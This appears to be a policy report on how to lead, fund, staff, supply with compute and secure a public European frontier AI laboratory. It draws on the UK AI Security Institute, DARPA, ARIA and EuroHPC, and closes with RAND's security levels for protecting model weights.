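The British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, whose chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, had reported directly to the prime minister. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently called for AI companies to slow down, as chair. Hogarth reported to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that were building foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office, became director.

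Hogarth said the department employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The taskforce hired quickly from universities and companies, took the name Frontier AI Taskforce that September and became the AI Safety Institute in November. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes itself as a start-up inside government.

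Few of the AI Security Institute's original leaders are still in the same posts. Adam Beaumont, an intelligence official, replaced Ilott in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026. Leung stepped back the next month for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's careers page lists Irving as its former chief scientist.

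| Post | Holder | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chair from June 2023 | Ian Hogarth | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| Director, 2023 to autumn 2025 | Oliver Ilott | Civil servant |
| Interim director to August 2026 | Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Director from August 2026 | Henry de Zoete | Government adviser and start-up founder |
| Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Nate Burnikell | Civil servant, formerly deputy director of the institute's research unit |
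| Vice-chair from autumn 2026 | Jade Leung | OpenAI, then the institute's chief technology officer |

In 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, and a budget of £66 million a year. By July it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the science ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models, and with attracting top technical people for less than companies pay.

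The number of models tested is weak evidence of how much safer they became. Still, building a technical team of this size inside a ministry in three years is an achievement, and access to the prime minister probably helped. This access gave companies a reason to cooperate with an institute that has no legal power to demand their models, and let Hogarth offer researchers a chance to influence a government.

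That access has also survived two changes of prime minister. When Burnham broke up the science ministry in July 2026, responsibility for the institute moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the British government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The same office contains a new AI Taskforce for growth and public services. Ilott, the institute's first director, runs the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and so now works close to the prime minister on the government's wider AI strategy.

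Political access at home did not guarantee access to the models, however. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. The episode suggests that the head of a testing body needs diplomatic as well as management skills, particularly if the companies are in another country.

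The institute seems to have reached the same conclusion. In June 2026 it advertised for a director who would be an "equal co-leader" with its chief research officer. According to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the research officer leads on scientific direction and technical capability, and the director leads on policy, national security and operations. Both are responsible for the institute's strategy and reputation. Candidates for director needed a strong understanding of AI or a proven ability to acquire it quickly. They also had to meet staff before the final interview. This simple precaution might have warned the Turing's board of trouble earlier.

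This is close to the division between Groves and Oppenheimer, except that neither leader is in charge of the other. The advertisement gives no procedure for settling disagreements between them. If the research officer wanted to publish a result that the director thought would help attackers, the chair or a minister would probably have to decide, so a dispute about science could quickly become political. The founders of a new body could avoid this by specifying in advance which of the two has the final word on publication, hiring, security and large purchases.

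The titles have also changed since the advertisement. In November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* jointly as the institute's directors. Neither began as a research scientist, although Burnikell had led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. An official who has worked beside researchers for three years may understand the subject well enough to question them.

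### The case for entrepreneurial leadership

CFG thinks a European laboratory needs leaders who have built a research institute quickly before. It wants an executive team that can win political and scientific support and create "a culture of bold experimentation". CFG also wants a mix of technical and political people on the committees below the board. This fits its dislike of consensus, since members who vote need to understand what they are voting on.

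The argument rests on speed, because a laboratory that spends its first year learning how to hire will start its first large training run a year late and pay more for it. The Centre for Future Generations says that famous researchers such as Irving can attract others, and that building the computing infrastructure on time probably requires someone from industry who has done it before. It also says that a chair with political skill is vital for avoiding costly delays.

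These requirements describe at least three people: a scientist whom other researchers want to work for, an engineer who has built large AI clusters and a politically skilled chair. A search for one person with all these qualities could take a long time and still end with someone who lacks some of them. A team is easier to find, and a laboratory can replace one member without losing the others.

CFG's own example supports this reading. It credits the British institute's success to the "founding leadership" of Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Sunak. Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and helped prepare the AI summit of November 2023, but Hogarth was the chair and Ilott ran the organisation. The institute had an investor, a civil servant and several senior researchers at the top, and it is hard to say which of them mattered most.

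The British body is also the only one of the four that clearly resembles what CFG recommends, and it tests models instead of building them. Four cases cannot establish a rule about leadership. Three kinds of director, one head or two, and a powerful patron or none already make 12 combinations, and the four bodies also differed in money, size, country and purpose. They are more useful as examples of specific ways an arrangement can work or fail. The Human Brain Project's overlapping committees, for instance, would be a bad idea under any director.

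### Patrons, companies and technical advice

Entrepreneurial leaders often get things done because a powerful patron protects them from obstruction, and they may lose that protection when the patron leaves. Groves could order Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943, but the Atomic Energy Commission revoked it in 1954. Groves, who had since left the army, testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules then in force. More recently, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, resigned after President Trump took office, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

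A fixed term gives a director some protection if it is binding and does not end with an election. The British institute expects its new director to stay for at least three years, according to its advertisement, but this is not in the contract. A fixed term also does not protect the budget, which the minister used to put pressure on the Turing. A director with several patrons is safer. In a body with seven member states, a change of government in one of them should not be enough to end an appointment, as long as no single state supplies most of the money or compute.

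Ties to companies are harder to avoid, because most people who have built frontier AI did so at a company. In June 2026 the European Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as its AI envoy. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports that Siemens had helped to weaken the EU's AI Act weeks earlier. Critics said the appointment gave industry lobbyists influence over policy. An envoy mainly gives advice, but the director of a public laboratory could choose which company's chips to buy or how hard to test a former employer's model.

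Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with part of this. A director can sell shares, as Hogarth agreed to do, and leave decisions about a former employer to somebody else. But a leader who has worked for two or three of the main developers would have to step aside from a large part of a testing body's work. Selling shares also doesn't remove the prospect of a future job at an AI company. A waiting period before taking one would help, but it would put off good candidates unless the laboratory kept paying them during it. A builder with a billion-euro budget could easily afford a year's salary. It should also publish the director's interests, since researchers and member states are more likely to accept a tie to a company if they knew about it from the start.

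An official in charge of a technical body may be unable to tell whether the chief scientist has a good reason for extending a training run by a month or is making an excuse. A deputy with technical expertise helps, just as a deputy with government or military experience helps a scientist in charge. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had a navy captain, William Parsons, as an associate director. Unlike most of the physicists, Parsons knew how to turn a laboratory device into a weapon that an aircraft could carry.

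The deputy needs some independence to be useful. If the director alone can dismiss the deputy, the board may never hear about a disagreement between them. The deputy should be able to speak to the board without the director's permission, and the director should need the board's approval to dismiss the deputy. A director without technical training also needs more than one source of technical advice, because a single scientific deputy can be as attached to a favourite method as Markram was, and the director would struggle to notice.

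## Choosing research and supplying it with staff and compute

Suppose a researcher at a public AI laboratory thinks of a way to train models with much less compute. To test it, she needs four more engineers and five million GPU hours. Somebody has to approve the idea, sign contracts with any outside partners, hire the engineers, and either buy chips or get time on someone else's. A company that already has the staff and chips might start the experiment within weeks, but a public body can take almost two years, much of it spent waiting for deadlines, committees and signatures.

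### Peer review and programme directors

Most public research funders choose projects by peer review. They publish a call, researchers send in proposals by a deadline, other scientists score them, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, allows up to five months after the deadline for announcing results and another three for signing grants. Researchers may also have to wait for a suitable call before they can apply.

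Peer review is reasonably good at recognising sound research. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that, among more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, those with better review scores produced more citations and patents. Reviewers are less good at judging unusual ideas. In an experiment reported by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues in 2016, 142 researchers scored 15 medical proposals and gave the more novel ones lower marks. Averaging the scores adds to the problem, because a proposal that two reviewers love and a third thinks hopeless will usually lose to one that all three find respectable.

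In an ARPA-type agency, a single programme director picks a problem, persuades the agency's leaders that it is worth tackling, selects the teams and can later move money between them. Outside experts may comment, but the director is not bound by their scores. Giving one person this much discretion makes it easier to back a contested idea and to drop it when it fails. It also allows a director with a pet theory, or a circle of friends in the field, to do a lot of damage. These agencies try to limit the damage with short terms of office and frequent tests of progress.

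### How DARPA does it

The first agency of this kind was DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. President Eisenhower created it as ARPA in February 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, according to the House of Lords' *ARIA Bill* briefing. It has no laboratories of its own. Its roughly 100 programme managers (DARPA's name for programme directors) pay universities, companies and other laboratories to do the research.

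Managers usually stay for three to five years. They come from universities, industry or the armed forces and expect to go back, so their knowledge is fairly current and they have little reason to protect a career inside the agency. But a manager may leave halfway through a programme and hand it to someone who would not have started it.

A manager who wants to start a programme has to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, used to test proposals. In plain terms they are:

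- What are you trying to do, without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- Who cares, and what changes if you succeed?
- What are the risks, the cost and the time needed?
- What tests, halfway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The last question matters most for stopping a project. DARPA normally divides a programme into phases and sets a measurable target for each. Several teams often work on the same problem with different methods, and those that miss the target can lose their funding while the others continue. Researchers on a conventional grant, by contrast, usually keep the money as long as they do roughly what they promised.

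In 1971 one of DARPA's early AI programmes set several teams the target of building a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 per cent. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976, but DARPA declined to pay for a follow-up and did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until the 1980s. Even after the target had been met, the researchers' funding depended on whether the agency's leaders wanted to set another.

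### ARIA

The UK set up its own version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. The act allows the agency to give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. Officials can cite this provision when a newspaper reports on a failed project.

Ministers can give ARIA binding orders only where they consider it necessary or expedient for national security. They can block the appointment of an executive only on the same grounds. The act also exempts ARIA from public purchasing rules, so it can hire a supplier without running a full tender.

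ARIA is not fully independent of the minister, who can attach conditions to its money and must consent to its staff's pay. Non-executive members must form a majority of ARIA's board. The minister appoints the chair and most of the other non-executives, and can remove any of them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. A minister who disliked ARIA's research could not order it to stop, but could replace the board members who supervise it.

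The exemption from freedom-of-information law caused the most argument. Ministers said that answering requests would slow the agency down and put it at a disadvantage. Campaigners replied that DARPA is subject to the American equivalent, according to *New research agency exempt from scrutiny* (2021) by mySociety, a charity that runs a website for information requests. The British law also protects commercial interests already. mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) adds that very few public organisations have such an exemption, and that MI5 is one of them. The ministry then tried to withhold the evidence behind its decision, but the Information Commissioner ruled that it could not, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022). The critics seem to have the better case. An agency with 86 staff would notice the burden of answering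 requests, but Parliament could have capped the work instead of abolishing the right.

ARIA gives its programme directors a lot of freedom, but only after a demanding review of their plans. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a three-month incubation period in which a new director has to set out the resources needed, measures of success and checkpoints, and defend the plan to the agency's leaders and outside experts.

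By March 2026 ARIA had approved 15 programmes and had £514.1 million in active research agreements, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Its spending rose from £30.7 million to £152.3 million in a year, about £32 million less than Parliament allowed. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to its limit, because directors adjust funding as results come in. That is unusual in government, where a department that underspends risks a smaller budget next time.

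ARIA changed parts of Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, because the technology was moving so fast. It also doubled its investment in cheaper AI hardware by adding a £50 million laboratory where start-ups can test new designs. Another programme, on tools for collective decision-making, is on hold because its director is on extended leave, whereas a committee would have continued without one of its members.

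These figures show that ARIA can start and change programmes, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the research. ARIA's strongest claim about speed is that one team took an Arctic battery from concept to a prototype ready for field tests in three months, which ARIA says could have taken up to four years with traditional funding. The four-year figure is hypothetical, and the claim covers only one project.

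### SPRIND and the record of the copies

Germany's SPRIND had an ARPA-type mission from the start, but ordinary German budget rules applied to it until the 2023 SPRIND Freedom Act loosened them. The act also allowed exceptions to the federal limit on its staff's pay. Petropoulos and colleagues count SPRIND as ARPA-type only from December 2023 and think it is too early to judge either SPRIND or ARIA by results.

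SPRIND also runs competitions in stages. It pays several teams to work on the same problem in parallel, and a jury drops some of them after each stage. A frontier AI body could use this approach for methods that are cheap to test on small models, but it would be much too expensive for full-scale training runs.

The best evidence on whether such agencies do better comes from ARPA-E, the US energy department's version. Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that it funded in 2010 with similar companies. The funded start-ups later patented considerably more than every comparison group. They also did better as businesses than the applicants ARPA-E had rejected, though not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups. The patent results are an encouraging sign that the agency can produce inventions, but 25 companies in one field are a small basis for redesigning research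 funding. ARPA-E also picked companies it expected to do well, so some of the difference may have existed before it funded them.

In a separate study, Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that ARPA-E's directors tended to use their freedom to favour proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially where at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. The directors' discretion therefore changed what the agency funded, in the direction that supporters of this discretion had hoped for.

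An agency modelled on DARPA can fail if it lacks DARPA's budget and independence. The US Congress created a homeland security version, HSARPA, in 2002 and authorised a $500 million fund for it. The new Department of Homeland Security never gave it the budget or independence that DARPA has, and it did not become an important source of new technology. DARPA itself has had worse periods, which Petropoulos and colleagues attribute to added bureaucracy.

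A young agency is hard to judge, even when it is well run. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that a European laboratory should be content if only one programme in ten meets its goal. If each of 15 programmes has an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. A government that closed such an agency after 15 failures would quite often close one that had chosen sensibly. For the same reason, an agency that had chosen badly could blame bad luck for years. Milestones help because they show how a programme is going before it succeeds or fails.

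### Outside programmes and in-house teams

The CFG blueprint adopts the ARPA model for only part of its laboratory. A programme would go through these stages:

1. Someone proposes it through an open call, or in an area the laboratory has already picked.
2. A director on probation develops and defends the plan for three months.
3. The laboratory's leaders put the programme in a lower or upper security tier.
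4. It becomes either a network of outside teams, which the director coordinates, or a single team inside the laboratory.
5. After five to seven years it ends, and the laboratory publishes the results, licenses them or passes them to a company.

The in-house teams would follow the model of a focused research organisation, a non-profit that works like a start-up on one technical problem and closes when it has finished. They would run almost all programmes in the upper security tier. Outside teams would usually run those in the lower tier, though some might need a single in-house team for practical reasons.

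The blueprint calls for frontier work to be done in-house partly because some results, such as those from research into AI for cybersecurity, could help attackers. If the work were spread across a dozen universities, each would need protection. Building large models also takes a team that has worked together for a long time. When a training run goes wrong, the cause might be in the data, the chips or the code, and the people responsible for each need to sort it out together that day. Contracts between separate institutions are a bad way to organise this.

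Keeping some programmes outside is also politically attractive, because they can bring research money to countries that do not host the secure site while the main team stays together.

The practical argument is more persuasive than the security one, because it applies even to a laboratory like EFAI that intends to publish most of its work. But in-house teams are harder to stop. A laboratory that ends an in-house programme has to reassign or dismiss its own employees, whereas a DARPA manager who ends a contract leaves the university to deal with the consequences. Five to seven years is also a long time in AI, so it would be better to decide each year whether to fund a programme for the next.

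The two tracks would also compete for money. Large training runs can use up any budget, so the blueprint reserves at least a quarter of compute and staff spending for basic research, such as work on how models reach their answers. It also borrows the role of "systems engineers", technical staff who look across all the programmes for results that other teams could use. DARPA spent 7 to 9 per cent of its research money on such people in 2017. A laboratory with two tracks and a security barrier between them would need this coordination more than most, though the share seems high.

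### Pay

The researcher with the cheap training method now has approval and needs to hire four engineers. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. For the most senior jobs, more than half of the pay was a special allowance on top of a civil-service salary, so the institute was already using all the flexibility the pay rules allowed.

Anthropic was advertising research engineering jobs in San Francisco that year at $315,000 to $560,000, or very roughly £235,000 to £415,000, excluding shares. The lowest of these salaries is over 60 per cent higher than the top of the institute's range. Shares widen the gap. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. OpenAI's chief executive said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

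| Employer | Pay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 | Salary and allowance, technical posts |
| ARIA, 2025–26 | About £128,000 on average | All staff costs per full-time post |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $315,000 to $560,000 | Salary only, research engineers in San Francisco |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $1.5 million on average | Shares only, all employees |

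The ARIA figure is its £10.4 million staff bill divided by roughly 81 full-time posts. It covers administrators as well as scientists, and staff costs normally include the employer's pension and tax payments, so the average salary is lower than this figure. ARIA and the contractor-run American laboratories are both free of civil-service grades, but that freedom is evidently not enough to bring a public body's pay close to what companies offer.

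So public bodies have to offer other things. The AI Security Institute can let a researcher test models from several competing companies, which no company can, and take the results to ministers. ARIA offers control over money. The scientist who runs its programme on mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, directs a budget of £55 million, which few companies would give to a new arrival. A fellowship that ARIA funds to place AI researchers in British laboratories drew more than 600 applications for its first group, and 18 fellows were at work four months in. Many capable people will evidently accept lower pay for interesting work, at least for a while.

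That last condition suggests hiring people for fixed terms. A researcher can more easily give up £200,000 a year for three years than for a career, and brings up-to-date knowledge of how companies work. Fixed terms can work well for a body that tests models, but they are riskier for one that builds them, because a large training run may depend on a few engineers who have done one before and who need to stay until it ends.

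A builder can also pay a small group more. Employing 100 researchers at €500,000 each would cost EFAI €50 million a year, or €250 million over five years. That would be about a quarter of its first billion, but probably a better use of the money than buying chips that nobody on the staff knows how to use.

### Applying for time on a European supercomputer

European researchers who need more compute than their university owns can apply to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. Its AI Factories are supercomputer centres with chips suited to AI and staff who help users. Computing time is free. EuroHPC allocates 35 to 50 per cent of each machine through its calls, according to IT4Innovations' *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*, and the country that hosts the machine allocates most of the rest.

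Applicants must first choose a route. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, only companies can use the three "industrial innovation" routes. Scientists and public bodies use a different one, described in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025) gives the sizes and decision times for companies, and a presentation by Cordova Morey gives those for the largest projects.

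| Route | Open to | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies | 5,000 GPU hours | 2 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| Fast Lane | Companies | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | 4 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| Large Scale | Companies | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours | 2 weeks after a cut-off; two cut-offs a month | 3 to 12 months |
| AI for Science | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Varies by machine | Access within 1 month of a cut-off; one roughly every two months | 6 months |
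| Extreme Scale | Very large projects | Very large | 6 months of review; two cut-offs a year | 12 months |

An application to EuroHPC is usually about ten pages long, according to the University of Stuttgart. It has to describe the algorithms, how well they run on many processors, and how much memory and storage they need. An applicant with a new method may not know all this until the method has run on the machine. The smallest grants to companies require only a brief application, and EuroHPC checks only that the project is eligible and technically feasible. For AI for Science applications, experts also judge the project's quality.

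A start-up can therefore get 50,000 GPU hours in four working days, while a public laboratory with the same experiment may wait three months if it has just missed a cut-off. EuroHPC presumably wants to help small companies that cannot wait, but a public AI laboratory is in much the same position. Opening the Fast Lane to non-profit laboratories would improve the system at little cost.

None of the company grants is large by frontier standards. The maximum of 2.4 million GPU hours, spread over a year, keeps about 274 chips busy. EFAI's planned yearly supply is more than 40 times the maximum grant. A researcher who needs five million hours exceeds this maximum and would probably have to apply for Extreme Scale access. That takes six months if she applies on the day of a cut-off and a year if she has just missed one.

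The Commission found a quicker way to give one project a lot of compute. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, whose prize was up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year (*Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from Portugal's science funder, FCT). Applications closed on 13 April. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The competition took about four months, but it had only one winner, and the other applicants had to go back to the ordinary routes.

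### Why a reserved block is different

AI researchers seldom know in advance what they will need to run, so a fixed grant of compute usually suits them poorly. A team trains a small model, looks at the result, changes something and tries again, so each experiment depends on the one before.

Suppose each experiment takes two weeks to run and one week to analyse. A laboratory with its own chips can run 17 experiments a year. If it had to submit a new AI for Science application for each one, it would wait about two months on average before each experiment and complete only four a year. In practice, a team would put several experiments into one application and run them over the six months. But it would then have to estimate its compute needs before seeing the first result, and if the third experiment needed ten times the compute, it would have to apply again at the next cut-off.

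Researchers who have been awarded time on a shared supercomputer still have to wait, because each job joins a queue behind other people's. *AI Factories* (2025), a comparison of supercomputers with commercial cloud services, lists long queues among the supercomputers' weaknesses, along with a lack of elasticity, meaning that users cannot quickly get more capacity when they need it. Cloud services have weaknesses too, including slower connections between machines, which matter a good deal in training.

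A reserved block avoids most of this. The laboratory gets a fixed set of chips for a year or more, and its own staff decide each day what to run on them. EuroHPC has a similar arrangement for projects that it considers strategic for the EU. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gives Destination Earth, which is building a detailed digital model of the planet, 5 per cent of EuroHPC's time on five supercomputers. The project applied on 1 October 2024 without waiting for a call. The executive director assessed the request, the Commission gave its opinion, and the board approved two years of access on 27 November, about eight weeks after the request.

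Destination Earth's share is half of what EuroHPC may give to strategic projects. It can also use the other half until there is another such project, which EFAI could be. EFAI would still need far more compute from its member states, because 5 per cent of EuroHPC's part of a machine is at most 2.5 per cent of the whole. On JUPITER in Germany, Europe's largest supercomputer with about 24,000 chips, that is around 600 chips. EFAI's share would also be a percentage of the machine's time rather than a reserved block of chips, so the centre would have to clear other users off the machine for a big training run.

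Reserved chips sometimes stand idle. If a laboratory leaves 10,000 chips unused for a day while it debates what to do next, it wastes 240,000 GPU hours, nearly five times the largest Fast Lane grant. EuroHPC can reduce Destination Earth's share if the project does not fill it. An AI laboratory would do better to let other researchers use its idle chips, provided their jobs stop when the laboratory wants the chips back. Their programs would have to save their progress often, but most training software already does that.

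### Buying a machine

A laboratory that owns its chips can avoid applying for computing time, provided it can wait for the chips to arrive. The wait can be long, as it has been at MIMER, EuroHPC's AI Factory in Linköping, Sweden. The Commission announced MIMER among the first seven AI Factories on 10 December 2024, according to Brandizzi's *AI Factories*. Axner's *EuroHPC AI Factories* (2026) reports that its new supercomputer was still in procurement in January 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists the board's decision approving the choice of tender under 21 April 2026. Choosing a supplier had taken 16 months from the choice of site, and the supercomputer still had to be delivered and installed.

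The much larger gigafactories have also been delayed. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for at least seven of them, with a deadline of 12 November (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). The deadline for one of the two lots is now 4 February 2027, because member states need more time to finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). A young laboratory should plan to rent or borrow compute for its first two years, even if it intends to own a machine later.

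### The slow route and the fast one

The researcher's idea can take a slow route or a fast one. On the slow route, she applies to an EU call, hires staff after signing the grant and then asks for time on a shared supercomputer. On the fast route, she already works for a laboratory with an in-house team, a reserved block of compute and a director who can approve programmes. The hiring time in the slow column is the US federal government's average of about 100 days. Hiring in Europe probably takes longer, and vetting would add more time.

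| Step | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Up to 5 months after the deadline | 3 months of incubation |
| Contract | Up to 3 months | None |
| Hiring | About 3 months | None, if the team is in place |
| Compute | 6 to 12 months for Extreme Scale access | None, once the block exists |
| Total | About 17 to 23 months | About 3 months |

The researcher would save about three months by applying for compute while she was hiring. If she needed a new machine, the slow route would take well over two years. On the fast route, an idea small enough to fit into an existing programme could skip incubation and start the same week.

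Compute accounts for more of the difference in speed than selection does. Replacing the EU's reviewers with a programme director saves perhaps two months at the selection stage, while a reserved block of compute saves six to twelve. Even a brilliant director will not be much faster than a committee if the teams then have to queue for a supercomputer, yet founders who admire DARPA tend to concentrate on who chooses the research.

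Finding good outside teams and agreeing terms with them takes time whoever is in charge, and ARIA's own record supports this. The director of its mitochondria programme joined in April 2025. A plan published that autumn, ARIA (2025), lists the competition for research teams under October 2025 and June 2026, apparently the dates for opening it and signing the contracts. That is about 14 months from the director's arrival to funded research, even though ARIA is exempt from purchasing rules. ARIA can be quicker with smaller contracts. ARIA (2026) lists only three months, September to December, for two sets of partners in a neurotechnology programme.

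The fast route is fast because the laboratory has already spent months or years hiring the team and arranging the compute. It paid for both without knowing exactly what they would be used for. Finance ministries dislike that kind of spending and usually prefer to approve a project before its resources. The founders of a builder would have to persuade them to fund staff and compute first. A body that only funds outside research has less need for this advance funding, since most of its researchers already have jobs and many of their experiments will fit into an ordinary grant of compute.

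## Protecting model weights

Once a laboratory has trained a good model, the weights are worth stealing. Criminals could sell them or demand a ransom, and a rival company could avoid the cost of training its own model. A government might want the model for its armed forces, or to catch up with competitors. *After Mythos*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank IAPS, puts China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the leading American ones, which gives a rough idea of how much time a theft could save. An employee of a public laboratory could also leak a model without seeking profit, in the belief that taxpayers had paid for it and should have it.

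*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights are a better target than training data or code. A thief who stole only the data would still have to pay for training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. With the weights, the thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

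A laboratory cannot undo the theft of its model weights. The original files are still in place, so it may not notice the theft for months, and it cannot check a thief's promise to delete the copies.

Two companies have already had model weights leak after sharing them with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. A public laboratory with seven member states, several corporate partners and a network of universities would have many more people it might share copies with.

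### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to gain access to weights, in nine categories including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. It sorted attackers by skill and resources into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each security level is the protection that would probably defeat attackers in the class with the same number. The budgets in the table are the Centre for Future Generations' rough figures for the five classes.

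| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | $1,000 | Encrypted storage, two-step login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Top criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | $1 million | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, insider programme, constant testing |
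| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted in use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, only extremely reliable suppliers |

Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most to a young laboratory, because SL2 offers no protection against insiders who misuse their access to the weights, or against outsiders who get in with an employee's stolen password.

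Attack budgets understate what states can do, because a government that has already paid for its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by what an attack would cost from scratch. RAND also thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a developer would probably need help from its country's security services to do so.

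Higher security levels need more independent layers of protection, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one-in-three chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is about 11 per cent with two layers, 1.2 per cent with four and 0.015 per cent with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, the laboratory's protection effectively depends on that person alone.

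The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on what it would take to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A founder should therefore treat SL4 and SL5 as informed guesses about what would work.

### The main defences

Every copy of the weights must be protected, because an attacker needs to steal only one. RAND recommends keeping weights on a small number of monitored servers from SL2 upwards. Even this precaution is apparently not universal. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the head of a task force on SL5 said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, but that companies would probably end the practice.

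The laboratory can also limit how many people can read the weight files. Most researchers need to use a model or adjust it, and neither requires a full copy. They can work through a small program that accepts a few kinds of request and has no function for exporting the weights. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights themselves, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the program works well, hundreds of people can do their work without direct access, which makes this dispute less important.

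Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the way between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that step as well. In outline it works like this:

1. The laboratory stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. Before a chip can use them, it sends a signed report of the software it is running.
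3. The key system compares the report with a list of approved software and releases the key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's other programs and its administrators cannot read.

RAND's specialists overwhelmingly saw this as the most promising next step, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. According to *Security Architecture*, part of a 2026 draft standard for SL5, the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the main processor beside them, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products can withstand someone with physical access to the hardware. That is a serious weakness for a laboratory that keeps its weights in a building that someone else runs.

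An insider-threat programme combines training, monitoring of who uses the weights, and a safe way for staff to report concerns about colleagues. Requiring two or more people to approve a sensitive action also protects honest employees, because a criminal gains less by threatening one of them. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Its specialists disagreed about such measures, which may reduce staff goodwill.

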